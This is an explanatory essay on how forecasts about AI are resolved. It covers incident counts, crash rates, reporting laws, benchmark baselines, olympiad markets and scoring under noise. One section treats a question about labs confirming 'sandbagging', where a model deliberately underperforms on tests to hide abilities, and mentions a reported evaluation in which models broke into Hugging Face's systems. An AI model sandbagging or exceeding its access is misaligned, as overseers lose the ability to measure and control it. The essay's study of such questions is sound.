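In his August roundup, Atherton is unusually open about how editors' choices affect the totals. Reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo led him to go back through local news for cases that outsiders had missed. As a result, 15 of the quarter's 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, and without them the total would have been 133. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and shouldn't be read as a measure of how often harm occurred.

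The search also depends on money and time. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes annotating more than 5,000 reports by hand on a tight budget. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when further ones added nothing new or when time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of the attention it received. Question writers also have to specify whether they mean incidents or reports, since the AIID had about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025.

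According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but journalists may stop covering ordinary incidents as AI becomes routine. Companies' own disclosures have a similar problem, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

Software vulnerabilities show the effect at a much larger scale. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of the increase reflects better searching, because programmers did not start writing software with twice as many flaws.

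The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but the number exploited roughly doubled, from less than 700 (1.4% of the 2025 total) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). Some of that increase may come from better searching, since an attack counts only if somebody notices it. The answer to a forecasting question would have depended on whether it was about the total, the share or the number exploited.

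News-based incident totals can also be expressed as a share, in this case of all AI news events. A 2026 talk on the OECD monitor reported that the number of incidents was rising while this share stayed stable. The share corrects for growth in AI news, but it can hide a real increase in harm that keeps pace with that growth.

### Crashes and the miles behind them

A company with more cars on the road will have more crashes even if its cars are becoming safer. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. At a constant crash rate, its total number of crashes would have doubled in those seven or so months. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

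The noise in a rate comes from the count, so the standard error of a rate is the square root of the number of crashes divided by the miles. Take invented figures for a company with 40 crashes in 50 million miles one year and 60 in 100 million the next:

- The count rises by 20, which is 2 standard errors.
- The rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 crashes per million miles, which is 1.35 standard errors.

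A question about whether crashes will rise resolves YES, although the better evidence on safety points, weakly, the other way.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared those filings with the AIID's self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025. Each month, the AIID had between zero and four incidents, and California received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, so the AIID's monthly counts account for less than 2% of the variation in reported collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months hardly raised the correlation.

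The AIID's count was flat while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall itself is weak evidence, because a trend at least as steep, up or down, would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

Few AI products have a record of use comparable to a car's mileage. Mengesha and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's published figures, web traffic and surveys to estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They put the number at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for errors in their inputs,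 Mengesha and colleagues found only a 59% probability that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation while more people used them.

### New legal duties to report

Laws that force companies to report incidents would reduce the dependence on journalists and volunteers. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to national authorities. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply a year later, but in November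 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them.

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or a loss of control. New York's RAISE Act adds a similar requirement in 2027.

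None of this will produce a public list of incidents soon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that SB 53 does not require public disclosure of individual cases. California's office must, however, publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

Figures from such a reporting duty will not be comparable with earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every year and a database that relies on the press catches 200. If a new law raises the share caught to 60%, the count triples to 600 although nothing has become more dangerous. Rewording a poll question has the same effect, but the effect of a new law can last longer because companies may take a year or two to learn what they have to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe seven dimensions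 on which reporting systems differ, including their policy goal and who submits the reports, so totals from the EU and California would not be comparable with each other either.

### A forecasting question about a single incident

Some questions ask whether a kind of event will happen at all, not how many times. One example is *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging*, where *sandbagging* means that a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for instance to hide an ability. The question resolves YES if one of five AI companies or four named testing organisations confirms a case between February 13, 2026 and December 31, 2027.

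Its definition of cause is strict. The source must state that the model underperformed on purpose, and the evaluator must not have told it to. Other covert behaviour doesn't count. For example, the AIID's summer list includes an OpenAI evaluation in which models reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this would not resolve the question. There is no severity test, so one case on a trivial task would be enough.

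If a question depends on severity, its answer may depend on who or what rates it. MIT uses a language model to score each AIID incident for harm, and a newer model might score the same reports differently. People also disagree, and the AIID's editors write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) that some uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable.

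The sandbagging question also depends on search effort. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had checked more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no unprompted case. Under the Poisson model, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − e^(−expected number of cases). If one transcript in 10,000 contained a recognisable case, a search of 2,700 transcripts would have a 24% chance of finding at least one, and a search of 27,000 would have a 93% chance, even though the models were the same. A forecaster therefore has to predict how many transcripts the testers will read and how good they are at spotting sandbagging, as well as whether models do it.

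The deadline applies to the date of confirmation, so a case from 2025 that a company first confirms in 2026 appears to count, but a case from 2027 that it confirms in January 2028 does not. The rule is clear, though it gives a company some control over the answer. The criteria also accept private confirmation, which forecasters could not check. One of the four testing organisations, the US AI Safety Institute, had already changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, so a strict resolver could reject a confirmation from it.

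A question about a yearly total needs the same kind of rule for late cases. "Will the AIID record at least 400 incidents for 2025?" would resolve NO on Stanford's figure of 362 and probably YES on a copy of the database downloaded in August 2026. The criteria can prevent this by naming the day the resolver will download the database, and by taking the previous year's baseline from a copy downloaded one year before that day.

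## Case reports: AI forecasts resolved by ambiguity or a changed source

Organisers annul only a small share of forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a test by their company, FutureSearch. In autumn 2025, FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 questions on current affairs, all due to resolve by the end of December, and had other agents resolve them. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each.

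- The expert annulled three questions, each because the data source had failed. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of figures, and in the other two cases the sources named in the criteria didn't publish the data.
- The software had resolved four questions wrongly. Two received the opposite of the right answer, and two received an answer when they should have been annulled.

From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They put Metaculus' historical rate at about 8% and conclude that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. The comparison is weak, since 8% lies inside their interval. Their questions also ran for three months at most, while many on Metaculus run for years, so sources there have more time to disappear.

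The software annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, while the hand check implies that about 50 should have been annulled. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Two copies of Gemini with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, or nearly 5%.

These rates leave out questions that noise decided, because such questions always have an answer. Suppose a site asked 100 questions about whether a share near 50% would rise by at least one point between two polls of 1,000 people each. If opinion never moved, about 36 would resolve YES by chance, given sampling error in both polls and a design effect of 1.5. The annulment rate would be zero, and an expert checking each answer against the criteria would find no errors.

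### OpenAI's risk categories in the AI 2025 survey

One of the eleven questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey ended without an answer. It was one of four that asked whether OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous abilities would rise during 2025. The ratings came from the company's Preparedness Framework and ran from "low" to "critical". In April, OpenAI replaced the framework with one that had only three categories.

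| Category | Rating needed | Median forecast | After OpenAI's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | A model had already reached Medium | YES |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | A model had already reached Medium | YES |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN) | High | 30% | A category for biological and chemical threats replaced it | YES |
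| Persuasion | High | 40% | No category replaced it | No answer |

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues, who wrote the survey, announced that the persuasion and CBRN questions would both resolve as "ambiguous". But the CBRN question resolved YES at the end of the year. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet one of the old conditions for a High rating, which was giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a CBRN threat.

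There is a good argument for either decision. Before the change, OpenAI had described its High threshold in terms of helping novices create known biological threats, which is close to what the new category covers. But the question asked about a rating on a scale that OpenAI had stopped using. YES probably comes closer to what the question was meant to find out. The decision also made a large difference to forecasters' scores. Under the Brier score, a 30% forecast would receive a penalty of 0.49 for a YES, 0.09 for a NO and nothing for an annulment. On Metaculus, which carried the same question, forecasters at one point gave YES a 10% chance. They had to predict how the resolver would treat the new framework as well as what OpenAI would report.

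Eli Lifland resolved the questions and chose the scoring method. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland stayed anonymous on the survey's leaderboard for that reason.

### Benchmark scores that didn't match the question

All five benchmark questions in the survey received an answer, but none of the comparisons behind them was entirely clean.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
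| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | The result covers five of the seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | One starting score came from a test that the rules excluded |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | The result covers 39 of the 40 tasks, and the baseline was out of date |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI first published 66.3% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | OpenAI supplied the baseline and Epoch AI the result |

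The RE-Bench question specified "the original 7" tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covered only five. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* took its answer from AI Digest and divided the scores into ranges, so 1.13 falls between 1.0 and 1.2. The seven-task average would have fallen outside that range if the model had averaged below 0.68 or at least 1.38 on the two missing tasks. Either is possible, since the estimated maximum scores for individual tasks run from 1.25 to 2.53. Epoch AI adds that other leading models might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro's score if anyone had tested them.

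FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has the largest mismatch. Forecasters saw a baseline of 24% for OpenAI's o3, based on OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. The best score rose 16.7 points in 2025 when measured from OpenAI's figure, and 22 points when measured by Epoch AI throughout. A question about whether the score would rise by at least 20 points would therefore have resolved differently depending on who tested the baseline. The median forecast of 40% also looks a little luckier, because the companies' own tests would probably have given a result several points higher.

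The SWE-bench Verified problem also came from o3. OpenAI reported a score of 71.7%, and some forecasters used it as their starting point. But Binksmith and colleagues later said it didn't count, because OpenAI had kept the best of five attempts at each task and the rules allowed only one. The highest score that did count in December 2024 was 62%, which may help explain why forecasts were too high.

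On Cybench the error was in the opposite direction. The survey gave forecasters a best score of 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model, which the survey team didn't know. The final score of 82% came from Anthropic, which had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. The omission hardly matters, because the score with the missing task included would have been 80% or 82.5%.

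Epoch AI's later correction to the OSWorld score matters more, because it raised the score just above college students' average of 72.4%. A question on whether AI would match people on OSWorld in 2025 would have changed from NO to YES after the year ended. The comparison with students is loose in any case, because a July 2025 update changed most of the tasks after the students had attempted them.

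AI Digest's 2026 survey has rules for some of these problems. One of the survey's questions matches Manifold's market *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* The market uses OpenAI's latest version if the task set changes, and resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes a 2026 result. Using the latest version lets the question resolve after a change, but a new task set could still move the score without any change in the models.

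### A revenue baseline that was four months old

The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion.

The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If forecasters reached $16 billion by multiplying the baseline by 3.4, the same multiple of the correct baseline gives $21.8 billion. The stale figure would then explain about 40% of the miss, and faster growth than forecasters expected the rest.

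The word "annualised" also caused some confusion. Cotra first read the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which turned out to be close to Cotra's forecast of $17 billion. Cotra then realised that the forecast had probably come from multiplying the survey's annualised baseline, so the larger, annualised figure was the right comparison.

During the year, xAI bought the social network X, whose revenue has little to do with selling AI, so Binksmith and colleagues decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately. The original rules had excluded large technology companies to avoid that kind of estimate.

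### The mathematical olympiad's cut-off

In July 2025, AI models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was exactly the cut-off for a gold medal. Both models solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored zero on the last, so losing one mark on any proof would have meant silver.

The gold cut-off depends on how the students do. Marcus writes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that about 8% of contestants typically win gold, which would have been 50 of the 630 in 2025. He counts 72 gold medallists, of whom 45 scored exactly 35. (Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) gives 67 gold medals.) By Marcus' count, a cut-off of 36 would have left 27 golds, about as far from 50 as 72 is, and the models' same answers would have earned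 silver.

The choice of problems was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved before. A slightly different set could have given the same models a lower or higher score.

The two results also had different graders. The olympiad graded and certified Google DeepMind's result (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI didn't enter. Three former medallists graded its proofs, and all three had to agree on each score. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that small format changes, such as more time or submitting only the best of several attempts, can turn a contestant who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist. The article agrees that this matters for comparing models, but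 argues that nearly all students would still score zero with most of those advantages.

Forecasting questions about the event gave different answers:

- Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved YES for the mathematical olympiad.
- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO, because it required a model that some outsiders could already run.
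- Polymarket's million-dollar market was about whether "any AI" would win gold, but it named two outside bodies as its source, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. The last trades listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* priced NO at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

The Polymarket traders were betting on whether either body would recognise a winner, which the olympiad's own certificate didn't settle. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had almost the same weakness, since it relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the company that funds the prize. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls questions like these *misaligned*, meaning the criteria may be clear but differ from what the author wants to know. In Gil's example, North Korea launched a missile, but a contract on the launch resolved NO because it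 required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it.

Another market relied on two people instead of an institution to judge the outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, who put the chance below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put it above 16%. It would resolve YES if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, and one of them bet 10,000 units of play money on NO as they argued. Christiano then clarified that only the 2025 olympiad would count, because the AI had to exist before the contest. This settled the question, but traders had already bet on different readings of the same text.

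### Scott Alexander's bet on AI images

In June 2022 the writer Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an AI image generator would be able to follow complicated prompts. The test used five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image had every detail right.

That September, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory with images from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate images of people, so the prompts used robots instead. Readers objected to the substitution and to details in the pictures, and Alexander withdrew the claim. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that the bet was later settled with images from a newer OpenAI model.

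Taking the best of ten images made the bet very sensitive to how strict the judge was. Suppose a judge would accept one image in ten. The chance of at least one acceptable image for a prompt is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance of winning the bet by passing at least three of the five prompts is 77%. If a stricter judge would accept only one image in twenty, the chance of winning falls to 32%.

### The expert panel that had to predict itself

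The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI experts and others. For one question in its 2025 report, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

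The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

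A worked example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 17% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The average share this expert expects is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.17 = 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23

So an answer of 23% can come from someone who thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely, or from someone who thinks it is 23% likely and expects the whole panel to agree in 2030. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the published answers, and some respondents may have given a probability anyway.

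Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the format, saying it lets the institute reward accurate answers. Murphy has a point, since no published figure will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", while the panel's votes can be counted. But by early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

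A vote in 2030 will also depend on how panellists read the scenarios, which experts already interpret very differently. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario close to human-level AI, while Murphy reported that some people thought it had already happened.

### Two Metaculus results from 2026

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points a year before the spring 2026 comparison.

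A question asking whether AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026, "according to Metaculus", would resolve YES on the Cup and NO on the team comparison. These results are compatible because the two contests measure different things. The Cup ranks single entrants, so its winner is the best of many and probably had some luck. The team comparison pools ten forecasts on each side, which averages out part of their individual errors, and its 0.26-point gap is small enough that a different set of questions could easily reverse it. Both results show that AI had caught up with very good human forecasters, which is a much larger change than the difference between the two answers.

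A question about whether bots match the best humans could also resolve YES on less reliable evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that most claims that they do came from tests on questions that had already resolved, and that live tests with large samples had not reliably reproduced those results.

### Causes of the trouble

The table sorts the cases by cause. It includes the survey's question on public attention to technology, whose answer depended on the value given to Gallup's asterisk.

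| Case | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's three annulled questions | Vanished source | Unclear wording, in two |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating | Vanished source | |
| OpenAI's CBRN rating | Changed measure | Resolver's judgement |
| RE-Bench and Cybench | Changed measure | Resolver's judgement |
| SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and FrontierMath | Changed measure | |
| Combined AI revenue | Changed measure | Unclear wording, resolver's judgement |
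| Public attention to technology | Noise | Resolver's judgement |
| Olympiad score and cut-off | Noise | Resolver's judgement |
| Olympiad markets | Unclear wording | |
| Alexander's image bet | Resolver's judgement | Unclear wording, noise |
| LEAP scenarios | Unclear wording | Resolver's judgement |
| Bots against human forecasters | Unclear wording | Noise |

The annulments in the table all happened because a source disappeared. Questions affected by the other causes still resolved, even when a different resolver or test would have produced a different answer.

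Noise is probably more common than the table shows. Everyone can see a missing category or a disputed wording, but a single published result looks the same whether or not luck produced it. Detecting luck requires taking a second sample or doing a calculation, and few people do either after a question has resolved.

These cases can't show how often AI questions go wrong, because people write about disputes and seldom about questions that resolved without one. The 2025 survey is the only complete set here, and one of its eleven questions was annulled. That rate of 9% is close to Metaculus' rate, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 41%. Eight of the other ten questions had some problem with the measure, the baseline or the rounding. That count is probably higher than usual because the organisers and forecasters published so much about how each question resolved. In most of the eight, the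 problem was too small to change whether the forecasters had been roughly right.

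## Writing the question: choosing a source, a threshold and fallback rules

A question writer chooses which number settles the question, how far it has to move and what happens if nobody publishes it. Those choices determine how much noise affects the answer, even though the writer can't make Gallup interview more people or METR write longer tasks.

Reducing noise in the question is worthwhile even though good forecasters allow for it themselves. Someone who is certain that opinion will improve, but thinks the poll has a 30% chance of missing the improvement, should answer 70%. That forecast is honest and gives the best expected Brier score, but the organiser can no longer easily tell this forecaster from one who knows nothing.

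### What noise costs when forecasters allow for it

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and noise flips the question's resolution with probability e. One forecaster knows whether the event will happen, and another has no idea.

- The uninformed forecaster answers 50% and scores 0.25 every time.
- The informed forecaster answers 1 − e if the event will happen and e if it won't. The score is e² when the resolution is right and (1 − e)² when noise has flipped it.
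- The informed forecaster's average score is (1 − e) × e² + e × (1 − e)², which simplifies to e(1 − e).

The gap between the two is therefore

0.25 − e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)² / 4

Without noise, the gap is 0.25. The table's last column gives the number of questions at which the expected gap equals its margin of error.

| Chance that noise flips the answer | Informed forecaster's average score | Gap | Questions needed |
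|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 27 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 81 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | about 370 |

The comparison is between a forecaster with perfect knowledge and one with none. Real forecasters differ by much less, so a tournament of noisy questions may never show who is better.

Noise also changes what a published forecast means. If noise flips the answer with probability e, a forecaster who gives the event probability p should forecast e + (1 − 2e)p for the resolution. When noise flips 5% of answers, somebody who gives the event a 2% chance should answer 6.8%, and a reader who takes 6.8% as the chance of the event will overestimate the risk more than threefold. Mistakes by the resolver have the same effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that with a constant rate of wrong resolutions, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic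 score (another common scoring rule) by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the true ones. It cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Weather forecasters have the same problem, because rain gauges and radar make errors. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, notes that ordinary scores reward good forecasts of the observation, which can differ from good forecasts of the truth. These scores can also hide changes in skill when the quality of observations changes. In the table above, the score of a forecaster with perfect knowledge worsens from 0.09 to 0.21 if the noise rises from 10% to 30%.

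Ferro's remedy is a corrected score that equals, on average, the score the forecast would have received against the truth. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a version for yes/no questions. If noise is equally likely to flip a YES and a NO, it is

corrected score = [ (1 − e) × S − e × S′ ] / (1 − 2e)

where S is the forecast's score for the published answer and S′ is its score for the opposite answer. Take a forecast of 90%, noise of 30% and an event that really happens:

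- If the question resolves YES, the corrected Brier score is (0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.81) / 0.4 = −0.59.
- If noise flips it to NO, the score is (0.7 × 0.81 − 0.3 × 0.01) / 0.4 = 1.41.
- The average is 0.7 × (−0.59) + 0.3 × 1.41 = 0.01, exactly what a 90% forecast earns for an event that happens.

The correction restores the gap between the informed and uninformed forecasters to 0.25. But the organiser still needs 81 questions to detect the gap, because the correction makes individual scores vary widely and can't recover information missing from the noisy answer.

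It also requires the organiser to know the error rate. *Replication Markets* (2020), which tested such scores on forecasts of which scientific results would replicate, describes the remaining challenge as finding a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known. Sampling theory gives the noise in a poll, but the chance of a flip also depends on how close the true share is to the threshold, which nobody knows. That chance is nearly a half when the true share is at the threshold and close to zero when it is ten points away.

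Numeric forecasts are easier to correct because they have no threshold. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give the logarithmic score for a bell-curve forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where y is the published value and ω the standard error of the measurement:

log σ + [ (y − μ)² − ω² ] / (2σ²) + a constant

This formula differs from the usual one only in subtracting ω². *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) illustrates that without this subtraction, even a perfect forecast of the truth looks too narrow. If a forecaster's estimate of true opinion is 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the poll has a standard error of 2 points, the forecaster should publish a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 points, for the poll result.

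### Four ways to settle the question

The simplest design resolves on the published number as it stands. It suits questions about the published number itself, such as which model tops Arena's table on the day a betting market closes. It also works when the expected change is many times larger than the noise, as with the best benchmark scores during 2025. In these cases, the criteria need only identify the release. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* starts with a question about whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026. It prefers a version that uses the first update of the New York Times tracker published after that date, so the resolver has nothing to choose.

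The second design sets the threshold a stated number of standard errors from the baseline. It is best when there will be only one new reading, the method is stable and a YES will make news, because the reading is very unlikely to cross the threshold by chance.

The third waits for more data, which suits measures that come out monthly or more often. Requiring two successive readings above the threshold protects against a single bad poll or faulty test run. Averaging the readings makes better use of the data when sampling noise is the main problem.

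The table compares these three designs for polls of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.5 and a share near 50%. In the fourth column, no change and a real five-point rise are equally likely. The two error rates in each row, a and b, then differ, and the Brier gap is (1 − a − b)² / 4. In the last column, the rise has only a 10% chance.

| Condition for YES | Unchanged opinion gives YES | Real five-point rise gives NO | Brier gap | Chance that a YES reflects a real rise |
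|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poll, 1 point above the baseline | 36% | 7% | 0.08 | 22% |
| One poll, 5.4 points above (1.96 standard errors of the change) | 2.5% | 55% | 0.04 | 66% |
| Two polls in a row, each 3 points above | 5% | 36% | 0.09 | 59% |
| Average of two polls, 3 points above the average of two earlier ones | 6% | 15% | 0.16 | 61% |

A strict threshold makes a YES believable but has the smallest Brier gap, because it resolves more than half of the real five-point rises as NO. The averages do well on both measures because they reduce the noise, whereas a strict threshold reduces false YESes by adding false NOs.

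The fourth design asks for the number and sets no threshold. Suppose a forecaster expects 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. With a threshold of 53%, a result that moves from just below the threshold to just above it changes the forecaster's logarithmic score by 1.23. On a numeric question, a result that moves a full point, from 52% to 53%, changes the score by only 0.16. An unlucky sample still lowers the forecaster's score, but it can't reverse the answer.

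A numeric question is best when nobody can say in advance which change would matter. Readers can pick their own threshold afterwards and read its probability off the forecast. The disadvantages are that forecasters have to supply a whole distribution and that "the median forecast is 41%" is a less striking headline than "a 20% chance of a majority". A numeric question can also ask about an average, as in an example from the Metaculus FAQ that asks for the four-week average of American jobless claims in July 2021.

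### Rare answers, late answers and long criteria

A strict threshold makes YES rare, and forecasts of rare events contribute little to an average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a set of 50 even-odds questions and 50 with a 5% chance of YES. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the even-odds questions averages about 0.125. Another who gives every rare event 5% but improves the Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and so looks better.

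This becomes a serious problem only when YES is very rare. Bosse and colleagues report that 29% of their questions resolved YES, close to Metaculus' rate of about 30% for yes/no questions, so a threshold that leaves a one-in-five chance of YES is not unusual.

If the chance is much lower, extending the period helps more than lowering the threshold. Suppose true opinion typically drifts by 3 points in a year, while the sampling error of a change stays at 2.7 points. The chance of crossing the 5.4-point threshold is then about 9% after one year and 21% after four. Real movement accounts for 55% of the variance in the measured change after one year and 83% after four.

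Averaging delays the answer, sometimes by months. Metaculus' FAQ allows a question, such as one about an election, to resolve on early results and then resolve again if the final results contradict them. A poll question could likewise resolve provisionally after the first reading and finally after the second. Someone who has to act on the first reading would still be better served by a numeric question about that reading.

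Long criteria are harder to defend, because each extra rule takes the question further from its headline. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) found that traders had formally challenged the resolution of 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules, so rules five grades harder had almost three times the odds.

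Markets with at least one clause for edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with markets that had none, but among markets with such clauses, those that covered more cases had lower odds. Mahrous' explanation is that people add a clause when they already expect trouble. These figures are associations, but they are a reason to write short sentences and, if a question covers any edge cases, to cover them thoroughly.

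People may also read only the summary. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of its forecasting software, warns against paraphrasing a market's fine print, because a paraphrase drops the edge cases that decide close calls. The best protection is a headline that summarizes the criteria fairly. "Will Gallup find at least 45% answering 'more harm than good' in 2027?" is longer than "Will Americans turn further against AI?" but much closer to the criteria. Everything else can go in the fine print, as Metaculus' guidelines recommend.

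### The letter of a question and its intent

No set of criteria can cover every case, and people who run forecasting platforms disagree about what a resolver should do when the written rules and the question writer's purpose give different answers.

Metaculus resolves on the written text whenever possible and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. It does this for fairness, because if two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. The background text can't override the criteria. If the text doesn't fit what happened, Metaculus would rather cancel the question than guess. Since April 2023 it has distinguished *ambiguous* questions, where nobody can establish what happened, from *annulled* ones, where the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them.

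The essay *Systematizing Epistemics* gives intent a larger role, recommending that forecasts be treated by default as being about the underlying issue. It describes any guidance about a question's motive as useful, especially when experts decide the outcome. A reader commented that the essay's own principles, such as well-specified criteria, would still make most forecasting depend on rules.

Knowing what a question is meant to test may not be enough to resolve it. Gil describes a 2016 bet about restaurants regularly selling cultured meat. Both sides knew what the bet was meant to test, but near the end of 2021 they couldn't tell how it should resolve and needed an arbiter, because "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" all turned out to be unclear.

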